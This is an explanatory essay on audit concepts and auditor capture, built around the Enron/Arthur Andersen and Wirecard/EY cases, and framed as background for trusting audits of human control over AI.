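# Auditor capture in corporate scandals, and what rivals would need before trusting audits of human control over AI

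## What an audit certifies and for whom

In an audit, an outside expert examines somebody else's claim and signs a conclusion for people who cannot check the claim themselves. In the familiar yearly audit of a company's accounts, an accounting firm examines the records behind the company's reported sales, debts and profit, and investors and lenders act on those figures partly because the firm has vouched for them. Inspectors and certifiers do similar work on nursing homes, children's toys and organic food. An attestation is any signed statement by an outsider that another party's claim meets stated criteria, and an audit is the most thorough kind.

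An audit opinion can be false. The American energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, and the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020, had both received favourable audit opinions for years. One explanation for such failures is auditor capture, in which the auditor's judgement comes to serve the company being audited instead of the people who rely on the audit, whether the auditor intends this or not. Accountants, economists and legislators have argued for decades about how capture happens and what prevents it. Their answers now matter outside accounting too, because a company or state may want to know whether it can believe an auditor who certifies that a rival still keeps humans in control of its AI systems.

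### The three parties

Every audit involves an auditee, whose claim is being checked, an auditor, and a relying party, who acts on the auditor's conclusion without being able to check the claim. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes auditing rules for use around the world, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the intended users in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), its general standard for checking claims other than past financial results. The standard defines the purpose of the work as raising the confidence of users other than the responsible party. Guidance from ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, explains that an engagement without at least one such user does not meet the international framework.

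Auditors often don't know exactly who will rely on their work. Someone who buys shares next spring, for example, relies on accounts that an auditor signed this winter. ICAEW expects practitioners to accept work for unidentified users only if they can picture a typical one, such as an investor, because an auditor who doesn't know what users need may be unable to judge whether the criteria are suitable. A lender wants to know whether the borrower can repay, but a competitor would want to know other things and might find the same opinion useless.

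The IAASB has a separate term, the engaging party, for whoever hires the practitioner. Users sometimes hire the practitioner themselves, but in company audits the auditee normally pays.

### From claim to signed opinion

A hypothetical pump manufacturer reports a pre-tax profit of €20 million for the year and €40 million in the bank at year-end.

The auditor first needs criteria to measure the claim against. For accounts, these are a published set of accounting rules. The rules settle, for example, whether a pump shipped on 30 December and paid for in February counts toward the earlier year's sales. Without such rules, the auditor and the company could both be honest and still disagree about the profit.

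The auditor has to decide how large an error would matter. Auditors don't check every invoice, and a misstatement counts as material only if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Suppose the auditor sets the threshold at €1 million, or 5% of profit. If a sales manager steals €3,000 a month, the thefts fall far below that threshold, and the company can receive a favourable opinion while they continue.

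The auditor then gathers evidence by counting pumps in the warehouse, tracing a sample of sales from order to payment, and writing to the bank to ask for the balance. The bank's reply is an external confirmation, meaning evidence that reaches the auditor without passing through the auditee. The IAASB distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence (its quantity) from its appropriateness (its quality). Twelve monthly bank statements supplied by the finance director add quantity but little quality, because a director who can forge one can forge them all. A single letter sent directly by the bank is better evidence than all twelve. At Wirecard, the audit firm EY accepted evidence that came through the client.

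Suppose the bank confirms the balance, and the only sizeable error is €300,000 of January sales booked in December. The auditor asks for a correction and signs an unqualified, or "clean", opinion, stating that the accounts give a true and fair view under the accounting rules. If the error had been €5 million and the company had refused to correct it, the auditor would have had to qualify the opinion or reject the accounts as a whole. If the bank had never answered and the auditor had found no other good evidence, there would have been no basis for a clean opinion. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner in that position must decline to give a conclusion, or resign where the law permits, if a qualified conclusion would leave users poorly informed.

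When auditors give a pump manufacturer a clean opinion, they conclude that its financial statements follow the accounting rules, with no errors above the materiality threshold. They do not assess whether the pumps are good or the shares are worth their price.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The opinion on the pump maker's accounts gives reasonable assurance, the higher of the IAASB's two levels. The levels differ in how much engagement risk they allow, meaning the risk that the practitioner signs an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and state the conclusion as a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and concludes only whether anything has come to light that suggests a material misstatement. At the pump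 maker, limited assurance might mean interviewing the managers and comparing this year's figures with last year's, without writing to the bank.

The IAASB's definitions attach no percentage to either level of assurance. Limited assurance work need only be likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which is a low bar. A hurried reader can easily mistake "nothing came to our attention" for a finding that nothing is wrong. Graded levels have spread beyond accounting, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four for audits of AI companies.

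### Accounts and the controls behind them

An auditor can also give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud before they reach the accounts. For example, the pump maker might require two managers to approve any payment above €50,000. Even if everybody ignores that rule, the accounts can still be accurate as long as nobody has exploited the lapse.

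To check a control's design, an auditor asks whether it would work if people followed it. If payments need two approvals, a rule that lets a manager pick his own assistant as the second approver fails this check. To check the control's operation, the auditor asks whether people did follow it over a period. This requires a sample of real payments from across the year, with both approvals and some sign that the second approver looked at what he was approving. A company can pass a design check on the day it writes the rule, but it needs a history of following the rule before it can pass a check of operation.

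Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, requires auditors of the larger listed companies in the United States to report on controls as well as accounts. Under section 404(a), managers must assess their company's controls over financial reporting in each annual report. Section 404(b), whose text appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2012), requires the accounting firm that audits the accounts to attest to that assessment as part of the same engagement. Auditors had needed to consider a company's controls when planning their work since 1941, according to a 2005 speech from the PCAOB, the board that supervises American auditors. Section 404 also required them to publish a conclusion about those controls.

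That conclusion covers only the last day of the financial year, because the US Code's *Management assessment of internal controls* (2020) requires managers to assess their controls as of that date. A control that failed from February to August can still earn a good report in December if the company repaired it early enough to show that the repair works.

Small companies have long complained about the cost, and many are exempt. The attestation generally applies to companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $75 million, the threshold given in Mondaq's *The SEC’s Proposed Simplification Of Filer Status*, with exceptions for some small companies and recent arrivals on the market. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, proposed raising the threshold to $2 billion and exempting every company in its first five years of reporting.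 According to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), about 81% of public companies would then be exempt, though they account for only 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares. Many of these companies are already exempt, and the proposal would add 26.7% of public companies, according to an SEC estimate cited in Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*.

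The law professor George Georgiev (2026) objected to the plan in a comment letter, arguing that Congress designed lighter rules for young companies as a temporary on-ramp and that the SEC would make them the permanent default. Accounting firms also oppose the change, which puts more than $400 million in fees at risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Umesh's *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (2026). Their financial interest is a reason to look for other evidence of the work's value, though it does not make them wrong. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) gives early 2027 as the likely date for final rules.

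### Finding a falsehood and reporting it

There is no agreed measure of how good an audit is. The IAASB (2021) concedes that no definition of audit quality has won universal recognition. One of the two that researchers cite most, according to Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, comes from the economist Linda DeAngelo. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

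P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Suppose 100 companies each have a material falsehood in their accounts. The auditor discovers 60 of the falsehoods and reports half of those, or 30. The other 70 companies receive clean opinions. In 40 of these cases the auditor never found the falsehood, which is a discovery failure. In the other 30 the auditor found it but did not report it, which is a reporting failure. An investor reading the opinion cannot tell which failure occurred. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron were largely reporting failures, while EY's audits of Wirecard were largely discovery failures.

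The distinction between finding problems and reporting them matters because the remedies differ. Better training and tests might raise the discovery rate in the example from 0.6 to 0.9. With the reporting rate unchanged, the audits would then catch 45% of falsehoods. If discovery stays at 0.6 but auditors report nine of every ten problems they find, the audits would catch 54%. The two rates probably move together, since an auditor who would rather not report a problem has a reason not to look hard for one.

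A relying party can use the same numbers to decide how far to trust a signature. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) treats an auditor's name as evidence that should shift a reader's prior estimate of error. Suppose one company in ten has a material falsehood in its accounts and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 companies, 100 have falsehoods, and the auditor exposes 30 of them. The other 70 get clean opinions, as do the 900 honest companies. A clean opinion should therefore lower the reader's estimate of the chance of a falsehood only modestly, from 10% to 70 in 970, or about 7%.

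Outsiders know neither probability, which is why DeAngelo wrote of the market's assessment. They judge by what they can see, such as the size of the firm. DeAngelo argued that large firms deserve more trust because they have more clients to lose if a false opinion comes to light. Simunic and Stein thought parts of this argument very vague, above all the step from having more to lose to discovering more. Their objection seems right, because fear of losing clients motivates a firm to report what it knows but only indirectly makes it better at finding problems.

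Auditors and investors also disagree about what audit quality means. Rajgopal and his co-authors cite survey evidence that individual investors look for competence, while audit professionals look for compliance with auditing standards. By the professionals' definition, an audit that misses a fraud can still be good if the auditor took every required step. Audit committee members, the directors who oversee audits, come closer to the investors' view. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that they value accuracy most, followed closely by good communication with the auditor.

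### Independence in fact and in appearance

Competence mainly affects whether an auditor finds a falsehood, and independence mainly affects whether the auditor reports it. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which only the evidence sways the auditor's judgement. An auditor is independent in appearance if no circumstances would lead a reasonable, informed outsider to doubt that state of mind. An auditor who owns shares in the pump maker might report every error, but outsiders would have no good reason to believe that the auditor had done so. Another auditor with no ties visible to outsiders might still soften a finding out of friendship with the finance director.

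A relying party can observe only appearances, so rules on independence deal with visible things like shareholdings, family ties and fees. The everyday labels for audits are less precise. In *Outsider Oversight*, a comparison of audit systems across industries, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) call a company's check on itself a first-party audit, a check by or for a contractual partner a second-party audit, and a check by an ostensibly independent body a third-party audit. They reserve "external" oversight for people with no employment or contract with the auditee. A consultant paid by the auditee may therefore pass as a third party without being external, and the ordinary auditor of company accounts is not external by this definition either.

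### The expectation gap

The public expects more of auditors than auditors undertake to do. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap, and in surveys it appears most often over the detection of fraud. In 2019 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) published a survey of 11,000 people in eleven countries (Leung, 2019, *ACCA survey reveals what the public believes about audit*). Only 34% of respondents correctly identified the auditor's role as giving an opinion that the accounts are true and fair and free of material misstatements due to fraud or error (ACCA, 2019), and 55% believed that auditors could prevent companies from failing (Accountancy Today, 2019).

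ACCA divides the expectation gap into three parts. A shareholder who assumes that the auditor checked every payment illustrates the knowledge gap. An auditor who should have written to the bank and did not illustrates the performance gap. The evolution gap arises when the public wants auditors to pursue small frauds that present standards let them pass over. These distinctions are useful partly because a firm that did poor work can always claim that the public misunderstood its job. In the same year, a committee of the British parliament stressed a "delivery gap", meaning that auditors were failing to do what they already owed. ACCA called that concern legitimate but thought the expectation gap more pertinent, a view that suits its members, who are accountants.

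An auditing standard called ISA 240 sets out what auditors must do about fraud. Under it, the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud lies with the company's managers and directors (IAASB, 2025). The auditor must plan and carry out the audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free of material misstatement due to fraud. Relying on managers to prevent and detect fraud leaves a gap when they are the ones committing it.

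Audits seem to make fraud harder to keep up. Black, Nilsson and colleagues (*Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, 2018) studied the periods of misstatement behind SEC enforcement actions from 1982 to 2012. They found that misconduct was more likely to end just after a company changed its auditor or issued audited accounts. Their data cover only cases that the SEC eventually pursued, so they leave out frauds that nobody found.

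A revised ISA 240 applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors will have to apply what the IAASB (2025) calls a "fraud lens" when they assess risks, follow clearer requirements once they suspect fraud, and disclose more in their reports. They will still undertake to provide reasonable assurance about material misstatement.

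## Enron and Arthur Andersen: problems known but not reported

Enron began with pipelines and power plants and became a trader of energy contracts during the 1990s. It was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five biggest accounting firms, had given it a clean audit opinion every year. Throughout Enron's last three years, Andersen's partners had doubts about its accounting and put many of them in writing, so outsiders can now see what they knew and when they kept it from investors.

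Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries. William Powers, a law school dean, led the first at the request of Enron's board. *Enron* (Baird and Picker, 2002), a set of law school readings, reprints part of the Powers Report, which sets out his committee's findings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the second, reviewing more than 350 boxes of documents and interviewing 13 directors for its report, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen refused to let its staff speak to Powers, so its side comes mainly from internal memos, lawyers' letters and court testimony.

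### How a Raptor hid losses

Enron's trading business needed large lines of credit, and cheap credit depended on a good rating from agencies such as Moody's. Enron's managers therefore wanted to show low debt and smooth profits. They did this partly by moving assets and losses into separate entities whose figures did not appear in Enron's accounts. In October 2000, managers told the board's finance committee that such entities held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets.

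American accounting rules allowed this only if an independent investor controlled the entity and put at risk money worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Such investors were hard to find, and in 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, offered to set up and run investment funds that would fill the role. The funds, LJM1 and LJM2, did nearly all their business with Enron. Fastow later told two directors that he had made $45 million from them.

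In 2000 LJM2 supplied the outside money for four entities called the Raptors. On the figures that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected, partly from the Powers Report, Raptor I worked like this:

1. Enron set up the entity and LJM2 put in $30 million. Enron and Andersen treated this as the independent investor's stake.
2. Enron supplied nearly everything else, in the form of its own shares and contracts for its own shares.
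3. Within six months the entity paid LJM2 about $41 million, so Fastow's fund had its money back with a profit of more than $10 million. No hedging could begin until LJM2 had received this payment.
4. The entity promised to compensate Enron if certain Enron investments lost value. A promise of this kind is a hedge.
5. When the investments did lose value, Enron recorded what the entity owed it as a gain. The gain cancelled the loss, and Enron's reported profit stayed where it was.

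A hedge protects a company only if somebody else bears the loss. If an investment fell by $100 million, the Raptor owed Enron $100 million, but it had little to pay with except Enron's own shares. Enron's shareholders still bore the loss, but the accounts no longer showed it. The Powers committee said that Enron "was hedging risk with itself". Over about a year, the Raptors concealed losses of almost $1 billion, roughly as much as the $975 million in net income that Enron reported for 2000.

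The scheme also depended on Enron's share price, because a falling price reduced the value of the Raptors' only asset. Both the investments and the shares lost value, and within months the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. Andersen helped Enron keep them going. In December 2000 Enron had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, which carried them past the end of the financial year, and in March 2001 it committed more of its own shares.

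In October 2001 Enron closed the Raptors. It took a $710 million charge against its earnings and paid LJM2 a further $35 million to end the deals, although if they had been real hedges, LJM2 should have paid Enron. Enron also cut shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, because Andersen had decided that an accounting method it had recommended for the Raptors broke the rules.

### What Andersen's partners had seen

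Andersen knew about Fastow's conflict of interest before the first LJM fund existed. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, of the firm's central accounting standards group, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit. Neuhausen called a fund run by Enron's chief financial officer a terrible idea in business terms. "Conflicts galore," he wrote, and asked why any director in his right mind would approve it. Duncan replied that he "really couldn't agree more". He had told Fastow that Andersen would accept the fund only if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved it.

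Enron's directors approved LJM1 in a telephone meeting that June, with few questions, and received the proposal for LJM2 in October. Several of them later told Powers that they had counted on Andersen to review LJM2's deals. For Raptor I, a slide for the finance committee listed "accounting scrutiny" first among the risks and cited reviews by Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen as reassurance. Andersen, in turn, had relied on the directors' approval as its safeguard.

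The Powers committee found abundant evidence that Andersen, besides reviewing the Raptors, gave advice at every step from their creation to their termination. Andersen billed about $1.3 million for that advice. It billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM funds and an older entity called Chewco, on top of its regular audit fee.

In Andersen's defense, it did warn Enron's audit committee. At a committee meeting in London in February 1999, Andersen partners handed out a one-page chart that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. Duncan had written on his own copy that "we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A lawyer for Thomas Bauer, another Andersen partner at the meeting, told the Senate that Duncan had conveyed this to the committee. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

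Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee, testified, however, that he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits. He said that when the directors asked Andersen's partners how they felt about the transactions, the partners usually said they were comfortable. Andersen and the directors both had reason to shade their memories, since each faced blame and lawsuits. The chart shows that Andersen disclosed a high rating. But its partners recommended no change at the London meeting, and none of the directors whom Senate staff interviewed could recall Andersen objecting to any transaction.

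Even the bluntest of these briefings went only to Enron's directors. Investors saw the yearly opinion, which used the standard wording for a clean audit. Andersen's internal client reviews rated Enron a "maximum" risk in 1999 and again in 2000, but the published opinion gave no indication of this.

### Fees and internal audit

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that fees for the non-audit work first exceeded the audit fees in 1999.

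Part of that work was internal audit, the testing of a company's controls that its own staff normally do for its managers and directors. Enron called the combination an "integrated audit", and most of its directors found it reassuring. Jaedicke thought Enron benefited from having Andersen on hand every day and involved in its most complex deals from the start. John Wakeham, a director and an accountant, worried that the firm might be too close to management. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, told the Senate hearing that the integrated audit was a "terrible idea" because it left Andersen auditing its own work. Congress has since restricted such services for audit clients.

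Enron's board had required two senior officers, the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer, to approve every deal with LJM2, and managers later added a special approval sheet for each transaction. The finance committee was supposed to review the deals every quarter, but it held only one such review, and no member could recall seeing an approval sheet. In May 2000 Duncan had signed a letter committing Andersen to examine management's claim that Enron's internal control was adequate. An auditor testing whether the LJM controls were being followed would have asked for the sheets and the minutes. The Powers committee concluded that Andersen had not brought the failures to the audit committee's attention, but could not determine why because Andersen's staff would not talk to it.

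Enron's $52 million in fees mattered more to Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole. Andersen took in more than $8 billion worldwide in 2000, so Enron accounted for only about 0.6% of its revenue, and by that measure the firm could have dropped Enron with little financial loss. But Enron accounted for roughly 27% of the Houston office's audit fees from public companies, according to Healy and Palepu (2003) in *The Fall of Enron*.

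Duncan had led the Enron account worldwide since 1997, and his standing in the firm depended on it. His superior in Houston, Stephen Goddard, had run the Enron team before taking charge of the office. The two partners best placed to refuse Enron a clean opinion therefore had the most to lose by refusing.

This weakens DeAngelo's argument that big firms can be trusted because they have more to lose. Andersen as a whole had an enormous amount to lose from a false opinion on Enron, and it eventually collapsed. But the people who made the daily decisions about Enron would have felt the loss of that one client first. Big accounting firms know this, which is one reason Andersen had central experts such as Neuhausen, whose pay and prospects did not depend on Enron.

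### The winter of 2001

Andersen had a good opportunity to act on 5 February 2001, when 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them, Michael Jones, summarised the discussion in an e-mail to Duncan and Bauer the next day. The partners had talked at length about Fastow's double role, how much he earned from LJM, and how much Enron was keeping off its balance sheet. They had also discussed the profits Enron recorded by revaluing its trading contracts, which someone described as "intelligent gambling".

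The partners knew that Enron's fees might raise questions about Andersen's independence, and Jones recorded that they could foresee the fees reaching $100 million a year. They thought the nature of the fees should cause more concern than their size. They decided to keep Enron as a client, reasoning that Andersen had the right people and processes to manage the risk.

The $100 million does not prove that the partners acted for money. A firm that earns $8 billion a year has little need of one client, and they might have believed what they said about people and processes. But shareholders heard none of what the partners discussed, though all of it bore on whether Enron's accounts were fair. A week later, on 12 February, Andersen briefed Enron's audit committee again. Enron's corporate secretary noted a remark that in some areas the accounting rules "have not kept up" with the company's practices.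 By the end of February, Andersen had signed a clean opinion on the accounts for 2000.

In March, Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters at the request of Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey. Bass was one of the people on whom Andersen's risk management depended. He belonged to the same group of experts as Neuhausen and had repeatedly questioned Enron's accounting. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace*, by the law professor Kathleen Brickey (2003), Enron's managers considered him "too rule-oriented". Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, had visited Enron's headquarters in February. Enron's directors told the Senate that they had not known about the visit or the removal.

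Causey had worked at Andersen, and more than 85 Andersen accountants left for jobs at Enron between 1989 and 2000. Some members of the audit team were therefore checking the work of former colleagues, and Duncan went on holiday with Enron executives. Friendship and the prospect of a job at Enron could have made auditors more lenient even if nobody took a bribe or lied.

The removal of Bass is the clearest sign of capture in the case. Andersen had set up a check on its local partners, and Enron persuaded the firm to weaken it. The next partner to object would have known what had happened to Bass. Brickey adds that Andersen had let Enron's management overrule the expert group on technical questions.

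### The shredding

On 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its losses, Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, e-mailed Michael Odom, a partner in Houston who handled risk. She suggested reminding the Enron team of the firm's document policy, under which staff kept the final working papers of an audit and threw away drafts, e-mails and other leftovers. Odom forwarded the message to Duncan.

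Temple told congressional investigators that she had wanted the team to keep proper records of its conclusions. At a hearing in January 2002, the House subcommittee's chairman, James Greenwood, said that he had no reason yet to doubt her intentions, but that recipients of her e-mail reminder could reasonably take it as an instruction to destroy everything else (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel*, 2002). Brickey points out that twenty-one minutes after sending the e-mail, Temple opened a file on her computer to track litigation over Enron, which looks worse.

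The SEC notified Enron of an inquiry on 17 October, and Enron told Andersen two days later. On 23 October Duncan called an urgent meeting, and his team began destroying Enron papers and deleting files on a scale the firm later admitted was far from routine. Partners in Chicago and London also deleted or shredded records. The SEC's subpoena arrived on 8 November, and the next day Duncan's secretary told everyone to stop.

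Scores of people took part in the destruction, and by the January hearing the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had not found one Andersen employee who had objected. The partners had recorded their disagreements in drafts and e-mails, so the policy removed the material that could show an outsider whether an auditor had found a problem and kept quiet. In a training video, Odom had told staff that if they followed the policy and someone sued the next day, "that's great", because anything of interest would be gone.

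Prosecutors believed Andersen had a particular reason to be afraid. In June 2001 it had settled an SEC case over false audit reports it had issued on Waste Management for 1992 to 1997. Andersen paid a $7 million fine without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a permanent court order against further violations of securities law. If it was found to have done the same at Enron, it would be in breach of that order. By the time the SEC announced the sanctions, Andersen had already promoted one of the partners being suspended, and he had designed the firm's document policy.

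### Conviction and reversal

In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with one count of obstructing justice, under a law that makes it a crime to "corruptly" persuade another person to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. The charge concerned the shredding, and no criminal court ever ruled on Andersen's audits of Enron. Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction in April and testified against his old firm. In June, after a six-week trial, a jury convicted the firm.

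By then Andersen was already failing. Clients had begun leaving before the verdict, and SEC rules barred a firm with a felony conviction from auditing public companies without a waiver. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Its American workforce shrank from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000, and most of those who lost their jobs had never worked on the Enron account.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* because the trial judge's instructions to the jury were flawed. They allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen's people honestly believed they were acting lawfully, as long as they meant to impede the government's fact-finding. The Court held that a person "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuades others to destroy documents only if that person is conscious of doing wrong. It also held that the prosecution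 had to connect the destruction to a particular proceeding that the defendant had in mind.

Brickey, writing two years before this ruling, had called Andersen's legal arguments contrived. She was right that the law expressly covers destroying documents before any proceeding has begun, and the Supreme Court agreed, but it held that the proceeding must at least be foreseeable. The decision left open whether Andersen was guilty under proper jury instructions. The government chose not to retry the case because little of the firm was left to punish, and Duncan withdrew his guilty plea.

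### The case for Andersen

The reversal supported the view that the country had treated Andersen unjustly. Mary Ashby Morrison had already argued in *Rush to Judgment* (2004) that politicians, prosecutors and the press condemned the firm before anyone had properly established its responsibility. She has a strong case about the punishment, since one indictment over shredded paper destroyed a firm of 85,000 people and the conviction was later overturned. Whether Andersen failed as an auditor is a separate question, and the defense of Andersen there depends largely on how much Enron hid from it.

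Enron did hide some things from Andersen. In 1997 it needed a buyer for half of JEDI, an investment partnership it shared with a Californian pension fund, and Fastow's subordinate Michael Kopper set up Chewco to buy it. To stay off Enron's books, Chewco needed outside investors with at least 3% at risk. Cash from JEDI backed part of the supposed outside money, so Chewco never qualified. Enron had to bring Chewco onto its books in 2001, with a loss of about $500 million. Berardino told Congress that Enron had concealed the side agreement about this cash from Andersen. Prosecutors later charged Causey with, among other things, making false statements to auditors.

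If Berardino was right, Andersen mainly failed to discover the problem with Chewco, and the case should not count as evidence that the firm knew and kept silent. Andersen may still have audited Chewco poorly. The outside money came through a bank, and an auditor who had asked the bank directly about the terms might have learned of the cash backing that money.

The Raptors are harder to explain in this way. Enron's managers withheld a good deal from the directors, who said they never heard about the patches of December 2000 and March 2001. But Andersen had helped design those patches. It advised on the Raptors throughout, so it could hardly have missed that Enron's own shares were supporting them. It also knew from the beginning that the supposedly independent investor was LJM, a fund run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. Fastow claimed he did not really control LJM because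 its other investors could dismiss him. Andersen noted in a memo that they would need large majorities in two separate votes to do so, and called this "the very upper limit of what may be acceptable", but it accepted the arrangement.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, told an Andersen partner outside the audit team about the problems with the Raptors. By September Andersen had reversed itself and withdrawn its support for the Raptors' accounting, which led to the announcement that set off Enron's final collapse. Andersen deserves some credit for the correction, but it came when the Raptors were already failing and after investors had relied on a clean opinion for 2000.

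In their defence, Duncan's team may well have sincerely thought each transaction legal under the detailed rules then in force. His note from London reads as if he had talked himself into a series of close calls, and an auditor can be captured without knowing that the accounts are false. But an American appeals court had held in 1969 that following the detailed rules does not settle the matter, and that the critical test is whether the accounts as a whole present the company fairly. Andersen's partners had applied something like that test themselves when they listed "form over substance transactions" among their reasons for rating Enron a maximum risk.

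## Wirecard and EY: evidence accepted from the client

Andersen's partners understood Enron's deals and kept their doubts from investors. At Wirecard, EY's auditors spent years examining a line of business in Asia that probably did not exist. They signed clean opinions because they accepted evidence that came through Wirecard's managers or its supposed business partners.

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed card payments, mostly for online shops. It was worth €24 billion at its peak in 2018. In June 2020 it disclosed that €1.9 billion of its cash did not exist, and it became insolvent shortly afterwards. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, had given it clean opinions for almost a decade.

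The most detailed public evidence on EY's work comes from the German parliament's inquiry. In March 2021 its Wirecard committee appointed four accountants, led by Martin Wambach, to read EY's audit files. Their report, Rödl & Partner's *Wirecard-Untersuchungsausschuss*, concentrates on the accounts for 2014 to 2016. The accountants had one month, worked on EY's laptops in EY's Berlin office, and assumed that EY had done only the work it documented. They said they would not judge any audit as a whole. The report is therefore more reliable on the contents of the files than on the auditors' thinking.

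### A business run through other companies

When someone pays an online shop by card, a bank called an acquirer collects the money from the card company and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. The acquirer holds back some of the money for a while because it may have to refund the customer if the shop fails to deliver. Wirecard owned an acquiring bank but claimed to send much of its business to outside firms known as third-party acquirers, mainly Al Alam in Dubai, PayEasy in Manila and Senjo in Singapore.

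EY recorded the reasons for this arrangement. Many of the merchants sold pornography, dating or gambling, and Wirecard risked losing its Visa licence if it handled too many of them itself. In some countries, its bank had no licence to serve merchants. The partners therefore signed the contracts with the merchants and processed the payments, while Wirecard looked after the merchants and covered losses if a merchant defaulted. In return, the partners owed Wirecard a commission.

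On paper, the partner business brought in €376 million of Wirecard's €771 million in revenue in 2015 and 72% of its profit before interest, tax and depreciation. Wirecard's administrator later found that the business probably did not exist, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report* (2021).

The structure made invented sales hard to spot. Wirecard had no contracts with the merchants and only limited access to the partners' payment data, so an auditor could not follow a purchase from a shop's website to Wirecard's bank account. The partners were supposed to pay the commission after six to nine months, but in practice they kept much of it as security against defaults. The security grew with the business, so even a year of record sales could bring in very little cash. Yet EY's files up to 2018 contain no case in which a partner had needed the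 security.

Wirecard also booked revenue that its partners never owed it. If a merchant's fee was €5 and the partner kept €2, Wirecard recorded €5 of revenue and €2 of costs, although the partner owed it only €3. Rödl & Partner calculated that about 27% of the revenue for 2015 never involved a payment to Wirecard. EY accepted this treatment largely on the word of Wirecard's managers. Ten EY accountants, including a quality reviewer and specialists in accounting rules, wrote or approved all or part of the memo that justified it. The extra reviewers added little protection because the description of the business they read came mostly from Wirecard.

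### The 2014 accounts and the search for PayEasy

EY recognised the partner business as a major risk. For the 2014 accounts it brought in its own forensic investigators, which is unusual in an ordinary audit, to check that the partners legally existed, were independent of Wirecard and were financially sound.

PayEasy owed Wirecard €62.5 million at the end of 2014, about 18% of what Wirecard's customers owed it. In March 2015 the investigators in Germany could not confirm that PayEasy existed and asked colleagues in the Philippines for help. One of them went to the address Wirecard had supplied. PayEasy had moved out, and the building's managers did not know when it had left or where it had gone. Its website did not work. The Philippine companies registry had PayEasy on file but could not confirm whether it was still active. The phone number on the registry's latest document, from 2011, was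 always busy.

At 9:27 on 13 March, a controller at PayEasy e-mailed Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, to explain that the registry's online records were out of date. Marsalek passed the message to the chief financial officer, Burkhard Ley, three minutes later, and Ley forwarded it to EY at 9:58. EY's files show no attempt to verify it. The investigators' memo ended with no objections, and EY signed a clean opinion on 7 April.

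EY also asked outside companies to confirm what they owed Wirecard. The ordinary customers it selected owed €11.3 million in total, but EY received confirmation for only 10% of that sum and accepted internal memos from Marsalek for the rest. PayEasy and the two other partners it contacted confirmed their much larger debts with no discrepancies. An external confirmation is good evidence only if the sender is independent, and EY had just failed to establish that PayEasy was.

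A payment from a customer can also be evidence that the customer owed the money. On 30 December 2014, someone paid €23 million into Wirecard's bank on PayEasy's behalf. EY traced the payment to a company in Singapore and noted that the payer was an unknown third party. Its files contain no record of further work on the question.

### The 2015 accounts and the trustee in Singapore

In 2015 Wirecard set up escrow accounts for the security. In an escrow account, a trustee holds money for other parties until they meet agreed conditions. The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore company.

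EY first concluded that this money should not appear as cash in Wirecard's accounts, because Wirecard could not use it freely. It later changed its mind, arguing that Wirecard could get the money released within three months by offering a bank guarantee instead. Rödl & Partner found no evidence in the files that Wirecard had such a guarantee or could have obtained one. Counting the money as cash made the balance sheet look much healthier, since investors trust cash more than a claim on an obscure company in Dubai.

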